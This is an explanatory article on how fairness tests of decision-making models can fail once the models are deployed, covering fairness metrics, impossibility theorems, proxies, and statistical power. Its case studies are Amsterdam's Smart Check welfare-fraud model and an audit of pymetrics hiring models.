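# Bias that emerges after training: feature weights, behaviour in use and representative datasets

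## How a model's scores become decisions about groups

Bias that emerges after training is unequal treatment of groups of people that appears once an organisation puts a machine learning model to use, even if the model passed a fairness test beforehand. A machine learning model here is a formula that a computer has fitted to past cases and that an organisation applies to new ones, such as job applicants, borrowers, welfare claimants or criminal defendants. Developers often check a model before release by comparing its results for groups such as men and women, and they call it fair if the results are close enough. Concluding from this that the model will treat men and women equally in use relies on assumptions that can be wrong. Examining those assumptions requires understanding how a model's output becomes a decision about a person and what "equally" could mean.

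### From data to a decision

A lender that wants to predict repayment starts with records of past borrowers. Each record contains features, which are the information about a person that the model uses, such as income, and a label, which is the outcome the model is trained to predict, in this case whether the borrower repaid. Training adjusts the numbers inside the model until its outputs match the labels as closely as possible. In a linear model, the simplest kind, these numbers are the feature weights. The model multiplies each feature by its weight and adds up the results to give a score. Someone then chooses a threshold, the score that separates approvals from refusals, and that choice largely determines how many people get a loan. Developers also keep some records out of training as a test set, run the finished model on them, and compare the resulting decisions with the labels. A fairness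 test makes the same comparison separately for each group.

Amsterdam followed this path when it built a model to pick out welfare applications for closer investigation. Lighthouse Reports, an investigative newsroom, obtained the code and documentation for its report *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*. The model computed a risk score from 15 features, and any application that scored above 0.56 went to an investigator. The labels came from past investigations, in which staff had judged whether applications were "investigation-worthy". The city admitted that this judgement was open to interpretation, so these labels recorded staff opinions rather than hard facts such as a missed payment.

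Now consider an invented lender whose model is small enough to work by hand. It has two yes-or-no features, steady income (S) and long credit history (H), each counted as 1 if the applicant has it and 0 if not:

score = 0.6 × S + 0.4 × H

The lender approves anyone who scores 0.5 or more. Only four scores are possible: 1.0 with both features, 0.6 with steady income alone, 0.4 with credit history alone, and 0 with neither. So the lender approves exactly the applicants who have a steady income. With these weights and this threshold, credit history changes the score but never the decision. The score ranks applicants but is not a probability, so a score of 0.6 does not mean that 60% of applicants with that score repay.

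The applicants come from two groups, A and B, and group membership is not among the inputs. In each group half of the applicants would repay a loan if they got one; this share is the group's base rate. Steady income is a useful but imperfect sign of repayment, since 80% of those who would repay have it and so do 20% of those who would not. (The example assumes something no real lender knows, namely what the rejected applicants would have done.) For 1,000 applicants from each group, the decisions come out like this:

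| Per 1,000 applicants | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Would repay, approved (true positives) | 400 | 400 |
| Would repay, rejected (false negatives) | 100 | 100 |
| Would not repay, approved (false positives) | 100 | 100 |
| Would not repay, rejected (true negatives) | 400 | 400 |
| All approved | 500 | 500 |

### Measures of fairness

The selection rate is the share of a group that receives a given decision, here approval. It is 500 out of 1,000, or 50%, in both groups. Demographic parity, also known as statistical parity, holds when selection rates are equal across groups, regardless of who would actually repay.

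Equalised odds does take repayment into account, by comparing two rates. The true positive rate is the approval rate among applicants who would repay, 400 of 500, or 80%. The false positive rate is the approval rate among those who would not repay, 100 of 500, or 20%. Equalised odds holds when both rates are the same across groups, as they are here.

Predictive parity holds when the share of approved applicants who would repay is the same in each group. Statisticians call this share the positive predictive value. Here, 400 of the 500 approved applicants in each group would repay, so a positive prediction is correct 80% of the time in both. The true positive rate is also 80%, but only because of the round numbers in this example. A bank manager reviewing approved files would want to know the predictive value, while a creditworthy applicant would want to know the true positive rate, which is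 their chance of being approved.

The impact ratio is a group's selection rate divided by the highest selection rate of any group. In the example it is 50% divided by 50%, or 1. The EEOC (2024), the US agency that enforces federal law against discrimination at work, publishes the best-known benchmark for this ratio, the four-fifths rule. Under the rule, enforcement agencies generally regard a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact. A smaller gap can still count as adverse impact if it is both statistically and practically significant, or if the employer has discouraged one group from applying. A larger gap may not count if it rests on small numbers. For example, if an employer takes five of ten applicants from one group and three of ten from another, the ratio is 0.6, but chance could easily account for the difference.

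The four-fifths rule applies to employment, not lending, and its legal standing in the United States is uncertain. It is part of the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which four federal agencies adopted in 1978. According to the National Law Review (2026), the Guidelines define "selection procedure" broadly enough to cover AI screening tools. In June 2026 the Justice Department, in the Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), acknowledged that the Guidelines were still in effect but declared them unconstitutional, arguing that they push employers into race-based decisions to avoid liability. The EEOC plans to rescind them, with a projected date of January 2027, and Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that the proposal has gone to the White House for review. No final rule appears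 to have followed by early December 2026. According to the National Law Review's *The EEOC's Regulatory Agenda* (2026), rescission would not change Title VII, which would still provide the basis for disparate-impact claims. These claims concern practices that fall more heavily on one group without a good business reason.

In lending, too, a federal rule that took effect in July 2026 removed disparate impact from the regulation that implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* (2026) says it is unclear whether courts will agree. Residential mortgage lenders still face disparate impact claims under the Fair Housing Act, according to Consumer Finance Monitor's *CFPB's Final Rule Recalibrates Fair Lending Enforcement* (2026). These legal changes do not affect how the impact ratio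 is calculated.

The invented model satisfies every one of these measures because groups A and B have the same base rate and steady income is related to repayment in the same way in both. This result depends on the two populations as well as the model's weights.

### Why the measures conflict

Suppose the lender uses the same rule, but only 200 of group B's 1,000 applicants would repay instead, a base rate of 20%. As before, 80% of those who would repay have a steady income, as do 20% of those who would not. The lender therefore approves 160 of the 200 good risks in group B and 160 of the 800 bad ones. Equalised odds still holds, because both groups have approval rates of 80% for good risks and 20% for bad ones. But group B's selection rate is 32%, which makes its impact ratio 0.64, and only half of its approved applicants would repay, compared with 80% in group A.

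A better model would not generally get round this. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, derived the relation that ties the quantities together. Write p for a group's base rate, TPR and FPR for its true and false positive rates, and PPV for its positive predictive value. Then

FPR = (p / (1 − p)) × ((1 − PPV) / PPV) × TPR

The equation follows from the definitions, so it holds for any model and for a human loan officer. If two groups have the same TPR and PPV but different base rates, their false positive rates must differ. To raise group B's PPV to 80% while still approving 80% of its good risks, the lender would have to cut group B's false positive rate to 0.25 × 0.25 × 0.8, or 5%, while group A's stayed at 20%. The exception is a model that never approves a bad risk. It has a PPV of 1 and an FPR of 0 in every group, whatever the base rates, even if it misses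 some good risks. Equalised odds and predictive parity therefore cannot both hold when base rates differ and the model makes some correct approvals and some false ones.

Demographic parity is even harder to reconcile with the other measures. A group's selection rate equals p × TPR + (1 − p) × FPR, a formula that Asiaee and Aryan (2026) use in *Fairness Under Group-Conditional Prior Probability Shift* to study what happens when base rates change after training. If groups have the same TPR and the same FPR but different values of p, their selection rates will differ unless TPR equals FPR. A model with equal TPR and FPR approves good and bad risks at the same rate, so it is useless for telling them apart. Even perfect prediction doesn't remove the conflict. A lender that approved all the good risks and nobody else would approve 50% of group A and 20% of group B. If it instead approved half of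 group B, at most 200 of those 500 borrowers would repay.

In *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (2016), Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan proved a related result about scores before anyone applies a threshold. They treated scores as probabilities and set three conditions. Calibration within groups means that, of the people in either group with a score of 0.7, 70% turn out positive. The other two are balance conditions, which require people who are truly positive to have the same average score in both groups, and likewise people who are truly negative. All three can hold only if prediction is perfect or the groups' base rates are equal. They can hold approximately only if prediction is close to perfect or the base rates are close to equal.

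The two results overlap but are not the same. Chouldechova notes that a calibrated score can still fail predictive parity at a given threshold. If most of one group's approved applicants score 0.9 and most of the other's score 0.6, approved applicants will have different success rates in each group, even though the scores are calibrated.

These results settled part of a public dispute over COMPAS, a commercial score for estimating whether a defendant will reoffend. Journalists at ProPublica had found that black defendants who did not go on to reoffend were nearly twice as likely as their white counterparts to have a high-risk score. Northpointe, the company that developed COMPAS, replied that the score satisfied predictive parity. Chouldechova reanalysed the records of 6,150 defendants and confirmed both findings. The reoffending rate in the data was 51% for black defendants and 39% for white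 defendants. With those base rates, and with equal predictive values and true positive rates, the equation gives a false positive rate for black defendants about 1.6 times that for white defendants. The arithmetic doesn't determine which measure should take priority. Chouldechova treats fairness as a social and ethical concept, and much depends on how the score is used, because a false positive that lengthens a sentence is a harm, while one that brings extra support may not be.

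The theorems rule out closing every gap at once, but a developer could still narrow several together, for example by replacing poor data about one group with good data. Lighthouse Reports found that Amsterdam's original model wrongly flagged 44% of the non-Dutch applicants whose applications were in order, against 26% of the Dutch ones. Yet when the model did flag someone, it was wrong more often about Dutch applicants (40%) than about non-Dutch ones (33%). These figures imply that about 60% of the non-Dutch applicants and 47% of the Dutch ones in the data were labelled "investigation-worthy", so some conflict between the measures was to be expected. Lighthouse Reports overstates the mathematics when it compares the problem to whack-a-mole, in which reducing bias on one definition always increases it on another.

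### Proxies, and leaving group membership out

The theorems still apply when race, sex or nationality is left out of the model. In Kleinberg and colleagues' set-up, the scoring rule has no access to group membership, and they note that it can still be biased between groups.

The usual reason is a proxy, a feature or label that stands in for something else, as a postcode can stand in for race or medical cost for medical need. Suppose many people in group B do seasonal work and repay their loans, so that only 50% of the group's good risks have a steady income instead of 80%. The invented lender would then approve 250 of the group's 500 good risks, compared with 400 in group A, even with no record of who belongs to which group. Steady income would still help to predict repayment, but it would also carry information about group membership. Deleting it is not an obvious remedy, because the lender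 would lose useful information about repayment, and several harmless-looking features can together reveal group membership even when none does so alone. In the extreme case that Kleinberg and colleagues describe, no combination of features occurs in both groups, so the features identify the group completely.

The 15 features in Amsterdam's model included no explicit reference to gender, racial background or other legally protected characteristics, though the designers knew that some features might act as proxies. The original model still flagged 53% of non-Dutch applicants and 35% of Dutch ones. Leaving nationality out therefore did not make the model flag the two groups at equal rates, but the gap alone does not prove that a proxy caused the difference. The labels also differed between the groups, and the overall rates cannot show which feature was responsible.

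Even if the lender leaves group membership out of the model's inputs, it needs a record of who belongs to group A and who to group B to fill in the table above or calculate any of the measures. Lighthouse Reports could compare Dutch with non-Dutch applicants only because the city could link each decision to the applicant's nationality. Data protection law kept the individual records inside the city administration, so officials ran the tests there and handed over the totals.

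## What it means to find a model fair before deployment

A fairness test measures how a model's decisions are distributed among the people in the test set, but the organisation deploying the model wants to know how they will be distributed among people it has not scored yet. Using the test result to predict this requires several assumptions, and which of them might fail depends partly on where the bias comes from.

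### Three kinds of bias

Batya Friedman and Helen Nissenbaum, in *Bias in Computer Systems* (1996), sorted bias by its origin. Pre-existing bias comes from social institutions, practices and attitudes outside the system. If a lender's staff used to turn down good applicants from group B, and the lender trains a model on their decisions, the model will tend to repeat the pattern. Technical bias comes from technical constraints. For example, software that can read credit files in only one country's format will score recent immigrants as if they had no credit history. Emergent bias appears once people use a system, because of who uses it, on whom or in what conditions. A lender might build a model in a city of salaried workers and later use it in a region where incomes depend on the harvest.

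An unequal result can have more than one of these origins. A test before release can in principle detect pre-existing and technical bias, but it is less likely to do so if the test labels carry the same bias. Emergent bias is harder to detect because the conditions that produce it may not exist yet.

It is debatable whether such bias really "emerges", because a model's weights stay fixed after training unless someone retrains it. The invented lender of the previous section approved 80% of the good risks in both groups. If seasonal workers joined group B, that group's figure could fall to 50% without any change to the model. It makes more sense to treat bias as a relation between a model and the people it scores than to say it was already latent in the heavy weight on steady income. If latent bias counted, nearly every model would be biased, because for any model that scores people differently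 someone can describe a population in which the scores favour one group. The weights determine in advance how the model will respond to a change in the people it scores, but the unequal treatment begins only when that change happens.

A bias is "revealed", rather than emergent, when the model already treats the tested population unequally and the test misses it. A more careful test on the same kind of people would have found it. To anticipate an emergent bias, the developer has to test on different people or simulate different conditions.

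### Five premises

"The model passed a fairness test, so it will treat groups equally in use" is an inference that needs at least five premises:

1. The test could detect the relevant gap. It may miss one if it includes too few members of a group, compares the wrong groups or uses a measure on which the gap doesn't show.
2. The label records the outcome that matters. If staff judged one group too harshly when they created the labels, a model that repeats their mistakes will look accurate.
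3. The people scored in use resemble those in the test. They may live somewhere else, apply in a later year or reach the model by a different route.
4. What runs is what the developers tested. Someone may move the threshold or retrain the model, or staff may follow its advice for some people and override it for others.
5. The decisions do not alter later data. A lender never learns whether the applicants it rejected would have repaid, so its own records may never expose its mistakes about them.

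If any of the five premises is false, the test no longer supports the conclusion. The model may still be fair, for instance if the change in the applicants affects every group alike. Even if all five premises are true, the conclusion covers only the measure that the developers tested.

### How Amsterdam built Smart Check

Amsterdam's welfare model, Smart Check, is a good test of the inference because the city took fairness seriously and let outsiders examine the results. The city wanted to investigate fewer applicants, find problems in a higher share of the cases it investigated, and avoid bias against vulnerable groups. Investigators could demand bank records, summon applicants to city hall or visit their homes, so a wrong flag was a burden even for applicants who later received their full benefit.

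The model's 15 features included past benefit applications, total assets and the number of addresses on file, according to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025). The designers tried to avoid likely proxies such as postcodes. They used an explainable boosting machine, which adds up a separate contribution from each feature, as a linear model does. Each contribution can follow a curve instead of being set by a single weight. Because the contributions are separate, staff could see why an application had scored above the threshold of 0.56.

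The training data came from 3,400 past investigations. Lighthouse Reports notes that staff had labelled more than half of these cases "investigation-worthy", while the city's old process flagged only about 7% of the welfare population. The percentages are not quite comparable, because the first reflects judgments made after an investigation and the second includes people who were only suspected. Still, the training data covered only people the city had already chosen to investigate, whereas Smart Check would screen everyone who applied.

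For its fairness test the city chose the false positive share, which is the number of people wrongly flagged in a group divided by the size of the whole group. It wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. This is not the false positive rate, which divides the same number by only those group members whose applications were in order. If p is the share of a group that really is investigation-worthy, then

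false positive share = (1 − p) × false positive rate

Two groups with the same false positive rate will therefore have different false positive shares if their base rates differ. The first version of Smart Check wrongly flagged 17.7% of all non-Dutch applicants and 13.7% of all Dutch ones. The false positive rates were much further apart, at 44% and 26%, because the labels marked a smaller proportion of the non-Dutch group as in order.

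The city then tried this first version on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Investigators rechecked the ones it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. The model wrongly flagged people without Dutch citizenship about 30% more often than Dutch citizens, and people with a non-Western nationality almost twice as often as those with a Western one. According to the Pulitzer Center account, it also wrongly flagged men 14% more often than women. The city ran the same check on its caseworkers, which few organisations do, and found that they were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals.

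### Reweighting the training data

The city responded by reweighting its training records. Unlike a feature weight, a record's weight determines how much an error on that past case counts during training, so a case with a weight of 2 counts as much as two identical cases. Among applicants whom staff had labelled worth investigating, the city gave Western nationals more weight and non-Western nationals less. Among those labelled not worth investigating, it did the reverse.

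Some invented figures show why reweighting might work. Suppose the data hold 100 Western applicants, 40 of them labelled investigation-worthy, and 100 non-Western applicants, 60 of them labelled investigation-worthy. A common method weights the investigation-worthy cases by 50/40, or 1.25, if they are Western and by 50/60, or 0.83, if they are not. The remaining cases get 0.83 if they are Western and 1.25 if they are not. Each group now counts in training as 50 investigation-worthy cases and 50 others. A feature that helped prediction only because it correlated with nationality no longer helps, so the model is less likely to rely on it. The city needs to know people's nationality to calculate the weights, but the finished model does not use it.

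The repair worked on the city's chosen measure, giving the reweighted model almost the same false positive share for Western and non-Western applicants. The model still disadvantaged men, a bias the city had not tried to correct. The gap in false positive rates between full-time parents and other applicants grew, and so did the gap between Dutch and non-Dutch applicants in the share of flags that were wrong.

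Such trade-offs are common but not inevitable, as a second invented case shows. In group A, 500 of 1,000 applications are faulty, and in group B, 400 of 1,000 are. A model works well for group A but poorly for group B, perhaps because the training data contained few good records of group B. The developers collect better records and retrain the model, and the results for group A do not change.

| | Group A | Group B, before | Group B, after |
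|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty and flagged | 400 of 500 (80%) | 320 of 400 (80%) | 320 of 400 (80%) |
| In order but flagged | 100 of 500 (20%) | 300 of 600 (50%) | 120 of 600 (20%) |
| All flagged | 500 (50%) | 620 (62%) | 440 (44%) |
| Share of flags that were wrong | 20% | 48% | 27% |

The gap in false positive rates falls from 30 percentage points to zero, the gap in selection rates from 12 points to 6, and the gap in the share of wrong flags from 28 points to 7. Amsterdam's reweighting, by contrast, only changed the influence of records the city already had, without adding new information. Such a repair is more likely to improve one measure at the expense of another.

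### The pilot

In 2023 the city piloted Smart Check on nearly 1,600 live applications, and its flags now had consequences. Lighthouse Reports dates the pilot from June to August, while the city's *Researchworthiness* entry in the Algorithm Register, a public list of government algorithms, gives April to July.

The gaps came back the other way round. The model wrongly flagged women 22% more often than men, and Dutch applicants more often than non-Dutch ones. It also led to more investigations instead of fewer, and was hardly better than the caseworkers had been at finding applications that deserved one. Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman for social affairs, told the city council in late November 2023 that he was stopping the pilot. (Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI* puts the end of the project in the autumn of 2024.)

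### Which premises failed

The people in the training data differed from those in the pilot, which probably explains much of the excess in investigations. Suppose a score of 0.56 meant a 56% chance of being investigation-worthy in data where half the cases were. If only 7% of live applicants were investigation-worthy and nothing else had changed, the same score would mean a chance of about 9% by Bayes' rule. Smart Check's scores may not have been exact probabilities, and the old process's flagging rate is only a rough guide to the true base rate, but a threshold that looked sensible in the training data could easily have been far too low for ordinary applicants. Lighthouse Reports reaches the same diagnosis from the pilot's results, in which false positives had become much more common relative to false negatives, and considers the problem easy to fix by raising the threshold.

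A low threshold flags too many people overall, but that doesn't explain the reversal, in which the extra mistakes fell on women and Dutch nationals. The two problems may still be connected, because a gap between groups can change direction as the threshold changes. Suppose that, among applicants whose applications are in order, 35% of one group score above 0.56 and 5% score above 0.7, while the figures for another group are 30% and 10%. A threshold of 0.56 would wrongly flag a larger share of the first group, while a threshold of 0.7 would wrongly flag a larger share of the second. Raising Smart Check's threshold would have reduced the number of investigations, but its effect on the gaps would have needed a separate check.

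A general fall in base rates does not explain the reversal either. In the first model's data, about 60% of non-Dutch and 47% of Dutch applicants were labelled investigation-worthy. If reweighting equalised the false positive shares in data like these, then by the formula above, the false positive rate was still about 1.3 times as high for non-Dutch applicants. Most live applications were in order, so the shares would have been closer to the rates. If those rates had held, the model would have wrongly flagged non-Dutch applicants more often, which is the opposite of what happened.

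The reweighting may have overcorrected. The city calculated its correction from the link between nationality and label in past investigations, and that link may have been weaker among ordinary applicants. This could explain the result on nationality, but it explains the result on gender poorly, because the same reweighted model still disadvantaged men when the city tested it and then disadvantaged women in the pilot.

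Biased labels are another possible explanation. The pilot's errors fell on women and Dutch nationals, as the caseworkers' errors had. Enforcement staff decided whether each flag was justified. If they cleared women and Dutch nationals more readily than others, flags on those groups would look wrong more often, whether a caseworker or the model had raised them. This is conjecture, but it shows how hard it is to measure a model's bias using human judgements that may themselves be biased.

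The test also missed gaps that a broader test could have found. A city spokesperson confirmed that the bias analysis had not looked at whether applicants had children, so it could not have caught the gap that the journalists found for parents. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who had advised the city informally, had warned officials that equal results by migration background would not guarantee equal results for, say, women with a migration background. Checking every such combination is difficult because each one contains fewer people than the groups it combines.

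It is less clear whether the city ran the same system it had tested. The city had checked the reweighted model, but a flag's effect depended on what staff did with it, and accounts of their role differ. Lighthouse Reports describes the model as fully replacing the old screening. The Pulitzer Center says a human reviewed each application in parallel. According to the Algorithm Register, an enforcement employee first checked whether a flagged application was worth investigating, and staff could still refer applications that the model had not flagged. If staff filtered the flags, the burden on each group depended on staff's choices as well as the model's scores.

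Feedback from the model's own decisions probably contributed little, because the pilot lasted only a few months and nothing suggests that the city retrained the model during it. But earlier human decisions had certainly shaped the data, since the city had outcomes only for people it had chosen to investigate.

### Could it have been chance?

With nearly 1,600 applications, a gap of 22% could be a real difference or could be due to chance in who applied that summer. The ratio alone is not enough to tell which, because the answer depends on how many people the model wrongly flagged. Suppose exactly 1,600 people applied, half of them women. The table gives the probability that chance alone would produce a gap at least this large, in either direction, if the model treated men and women alike.

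| Men wrongly flagged (of 800) | Women wrongly flagged (of 800) | Probability of such a gap by chance |
|---|---|---|
| 40 (5%) | 49 | about 33% |
| 80 (10%) | 98 | about 15% |
| 160 (20%) | 195 | about 4% |

Chance is a reasonable explanation for the gender gap if the model wrongly flagged a tenth of the men, but an unlikely one if it wrongly flagged a fifth. Even in the second case, the 4% figure makes chance look less likely than it is, because the journalists compared eight demographic groupings and had a fair chance of finding a gap this large by accident.

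However, several gaps reversed at once, and Lighthouse Reports describes the one between Dutch and immigrant applicants as substantial. These reversals are not independent evidence, though, because the groupings contain the same people. If the women who applied that summer happened to be mostly Dutch, the same chance variation would affect both the gender gap and the gap between Dutch and immigrant applicants. The earlier 14% gap against men also had a margin of error. A proper test of the reversal would compare the earlier gap with the later one and allow for the uncertainty in both.

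Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, wanted about 12 more months to test and refine the model. If applications had kept arriving at the pilot's pace, the city would have received roughly 6,400 in that year. With that many, the probability of a 22% gap arising by chance would drop below 1% even in the middle row of the table. But continuing would also have meant another year of investigations prompted by a model that the city could not "definitely" call non-discriminatory, as de Koning put it. Stopping was defensible despite the inconclusive evidence of bias, because the model was also failing at its main task.

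### What the records can support

The journalists saw only the city's totals and had to trust that they were right. They saw no sign of tampering, and the numbers largely agreed with the city's internal reports. The city could not recreate its original split between training and test data. A model usually does better on cases it was trained on, so a test set that includes some of them can make it look better than it is. The new figures for the reweighted model also differed from those in the city's own bias report by more than rounding could explain, although they supported the same conclusion.

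The city's public account is more favourable than the pilot's results. According to its register entry, the model treats groups more equally than the existing process on almost all sensitive characteristics and assesses applications better than a staff member can. The entry describes the pilot as still under way, so these claims must rest on the earlier tests. It now lists the algorithm as out of use but still includes the claims. They may well have accurately summarised what the city knew before the pilot.

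After the pilot, the city went back to its caseworkers, whose errors, by its own analysis, fell more heavily on women and Dutch nationals. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who had worked on Smart Check, objected that this was also a choice for a biased process. In a 2024 letter to the council, the City of Amsterdam's *Afdoening motie 780 van het lid Veldhuyzen van de Lijst Ahmadi-Veldhuyzen*, Groot Wassink announced a different kind of pilot. Staff would check some people at random alongside those who had aroused suspicion, to find out whether bias influenced enforcement. The letter does not mention Smart Check, but random checks would supply outcomes for people whom nobody had picked out, which the model's training data lacked.

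## Whether the test could detect the bias

When a fairness test finds no significant gap between groups, the model may treat them equally, or the test may have been unable to detect a difference. The results of Amsterdam's pilot remained uncertain even with nearly 1,600 applications, and many tests include far fewer people from the group most at risk.

### Too few people

Suppose a lender tests a model on 500 creditworthy applicants from group A and 50 from group B. In the long run the model approves 80% of creditworthy applicants in group A and 70% in group B, but the lender doesn't know this. The rates in any one sample vary by chance. The standard error of the difference between them, which measures this variation, is

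√(0.8 × 0.2 / 500 + 0.7 × 0.3 / 50) ≈ 0.067

or 6.7 percentage points. By the usual convention, a gap is statistically significant if chance alone would produce one that large less than 5% of the time. The observed gap must then be at least 1.96 standard errors, or about 13 points. Since the true gap is only 10 points, the observed gap will reach 13 about 32% of the time. This probability is the test's statistical power. Roughly two times in three, the lender would find no significant gap and might call the model fair.

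Almost all the uncertainty comes from group B. Adding a million people from group A would raise the power only to about 34%, while testing 220 people from group B instead of 50 would raise it to 80%, a common target. The size of the smallest group therefore matters much more than the size of the whole test set. Reporting a margin of error also helps. If the lender observed a gap of 10 points, the 95% confidence interval would run from about −3 to 23 points, so the result would be compatible with both no gap and a very large one.

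Gaps are even harder to detect at the intersections of groups. If half of the 50 people from group B are women, a comparison of those 25 women with group A has a power of only about 19% for the same ten-point gap. Testing intersections also multiplies the number of comparisons. If a model has no gaps and the lender makes 20 independent comparisons, the chance of at least one false alarm is 64%. The simplest correction is to divide the 5% limit by 20, but that cuts the power of the original comparison, with 50 people from group B, from 32% to about 6%.

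### The pymetrics study

Combining results from several jobs or employers gives an auditor a larger sample but can hide gaps. In *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026) found this in the records of pymetrics, a company that screened job applicants for other firms. The records cover 4.2 million applications that 3.4 million people made to 1,746 positions at 156 employers between December 2018 and December 2022.

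Applicants played 12 or 16 online games designed to measure traits such as processing speed and willingness to take risks. For each client, pymetrics trained a model to distinguish the game results of at least 50 current employees in the role from those of random people in its database. The model scored each applicant from 0 to 1 and recommended those who scored above 0.5. Employers usually rejected the others without a person looking at their applications.

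The games did not collect applicants' names, race or gender, and pymetrics aimed to debias every model it produced. In a study that the company funded, outside researchers had inspected seven models and found that training constrained them to avoid adverse impact. The company's own researchers had also found no worrying differences in its combined results, and Bommasani and colleagues found the same when they pooled all their data. The models recommended 58.3% of White applicants, 56.8% of Hispanic, 53.3% of Asian and 52.5% of Black applicants. The lowest impact ratio was therefore 0.90, above the four-fifths threshold of 0.80.

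US guidelines, however, apply the rule to each job separately. When the researchers applied it that way, they found adverse impact in a minority of positions that received a large share of applications.

| | Black applicants | Asian applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Positions tested | 772 | 883 |
| Positions with adverse impact | 82 (10.62%) | 47 (5.32%) |
| Group's applications that went to those positions | 39,986 (25.87%) | 115,317 (14.74%) |
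| Group's members who applied to at least one | 30.70% | 18.53% |
| Extra recommendations at the most selected group's rate | 11,513 | 29,320 |

The researchers could test only positions with at least 30 applicants who had reported their race, so the percentages are of those positions, not of all 1,746. Using the same method, they found adverse impact on Hispanic applicants in six positions and on White applicants in four.

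### How the researchers tested each position

A position counted as having adverse impact only if the impact ratio was below 0.8 and the gap was statistically significant. For significance the researchers used a pooled z-test:

z = (s₁ − s₂) / √( p(1 − p)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂) )

Here s₁ and s₂ are the selection rates of the most selected group and the group being compared with it, n₁ and n₂ are their numbers of applicants, and p is their combined selection rate. The gap is significant if z is at least 1.96. The test uses a combined rate because it calculates how much the groups would differ by chance if their true rates were the same. In the lender's example, it would detect the gap about 39% of the time, slightly more often than in the earlier calculation.

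With hundreds of positions, some gaps would pass this test by chance, so the researchers applied the Benjamini–Hochberg correction. This ranks the tests' p-values from smallest to largest, where a p-value is the probability of a gap at least that large if no true difference existed. The p-value at rank k has a limit of 0.05 × k / m, where m is the number of tests. The largest p-value within its limit counts as significant, and so does every smaller one. With five p-values of 0.004, 0.013, 0.028, 0.045 and 0.30, the limits are 0.01, 0.02, 0.03, 0.04 and 0.05, so the first three count as significant. Without the correction, the fourth would have counted too.

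The correction is meant to keep false alarms to about 5% of accepted results, so most of the 82 positions are probably not due to chance. Before the correction, 136 positions (17.6%) met both conditions for Black applicants. Bommasani and colleagues think the uncorrected figures may also be relevant to enforcement, because an agency could choose to investigate only employers with apparent gaps.

The test did not show that the other 690 positions were fair. Some of the less popular ones may have had gaps as large as those in the 82 positions with adverse impact, but the test had too little power to find them. The 82 positions received an average of 488 applications from Black applicants, while the others received at most 166. Larger samples make a gap easier to detect, which may partly explain why the 82 positions are a tenth of the total but account for a quarter of the applications.

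About 60% of applicants had no recorded race, and employers could decide whether pymetrics collected it. The researchers expect that they undercounted adverse impact, because they could not count affected people whose race was unknown and could not test positions with too few applicants of known race. That is plausible for the totals, but in any single position the missing data could make the gap look larger or smaller than it was. Suppose 40% of applicants in each group report their race, and the model recommends 60% of those White applicants and 45% of those Black applicants, a ratio of 0.75. If it recommends 60% of the remaining White applicants and 55% of the remaining Black applicants, the ratio for all applicants is 0.85.

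The results for intersections were similar to those for race alone. The researchers found adverse impact on Black women in 56 positions, which received 43.84% of Black women's applications. That is fewer than the 82 positions for all Black applicants, but it does not mean that Black women fared better, because the samples were smaller. The comparison group can also differ, since an intersectional test compares Black women with the combination of race and gender that has the highest selection rate.

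### How pooling hides a gap

Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection* (2026), a summary by the same researchers, illustrates the problem with a tool that often recommends Black applicants for warehouse jobs but rarely for finance jobs, so that the two patterns cancel out. Pooling can mislead even when every job disadvantages the same group, as these invented figures show:

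| | White applicants recommended | Black applicants recommended | Black rate ÷ White rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Job 1 | 160 of 200 (80%) | 480 of 800 (60%) | 0.75 |
| Job 2 | 320 of 800 (40%) | 60 of 200 (30%) | 0.75 |
| Both jobs | 480 of 1,000 (48%) | 540 of 1,000 (54%) | 1.13 |

Black applicants do worse in both jobs but better overall, because most of them applied for the job with the higher recommendation rate. Statisticians call this Simpson's paradox.

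In the pymetrics data, large gaps in opposite directions can't be the whole explanation, because only four positions showed adverse impact on White applicants. The many positions with small gaps probably diluted the large ones, and differences in where people applied may have contributed. An auditor can avoid the problem and keep the larger sample by measuring the gap within each job and then averaging across jobs.

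### Why debiasing did not prevent the gaps

Bommasani and colleagues could not see how pymetrics developed its models, so their study does not establish why gaps appeared in models the company had tried to debias. Pymetrics may have checked the models on people who differed from the later applicants, in which case the bias emerged in use. Or the models may have had these gaps all along and the checks may have been too small to detect them, in which case the applicants' records only revealed the bias. The debiasing may also not have fully worked for some models.

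Sarah Bana, one of the researchers, told Smith (*Algorithmic Monoculture in Hiring*, 2026) that there was no causal evidence. She guessed that behaviour in the games acted as a proxy for race, and added that the employees used as training examples were probably not very diverse. Both suggestions could explain why a model favoured one group, but not why the vendor's precautions failed to prevent it.

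Nor does the study show that the models were more biased than human recruiters would have been, although Stanford HAI's summary says that such tools "increase racial bias". The researchers had no independent measure of applicants' ability and did not know whom the employers finally hired. (The summary also describes 26% and 15% as shares of Black and Asian applicants, whereas in the paper they are shares of applications.)

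A test of one model also cannot detect harm that builds up across employers. Among people who applied to four positions that pymetrics screened, 10% were recommended for none of them, more than the researchers would expect if each decision were independent. In an earlier experiment that sent fictitious applications to 108 large US companies, rejections did look independent. But the experimenters had designed those applications to be equally appealing, which weakens the comparison. Real applicants differ in ability, so several unconnected employers might reject the same people.

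### What New York City asks auditors to compute

New York City's Local Law 144, passed in 2021, requires employers to get an independent bias audit before they use an automated tool to screen candidates. For a tool that selects people, the auditor must calculate selection rates and impact ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two. For a tool that scores people, according to CIO Dive, the auditor finds the median score and calculates each category's scoring rate, the share of its members who score above that median. An employer may use a threshold other than the median, so the audited gap may differ from the gap in the employer's decisions.

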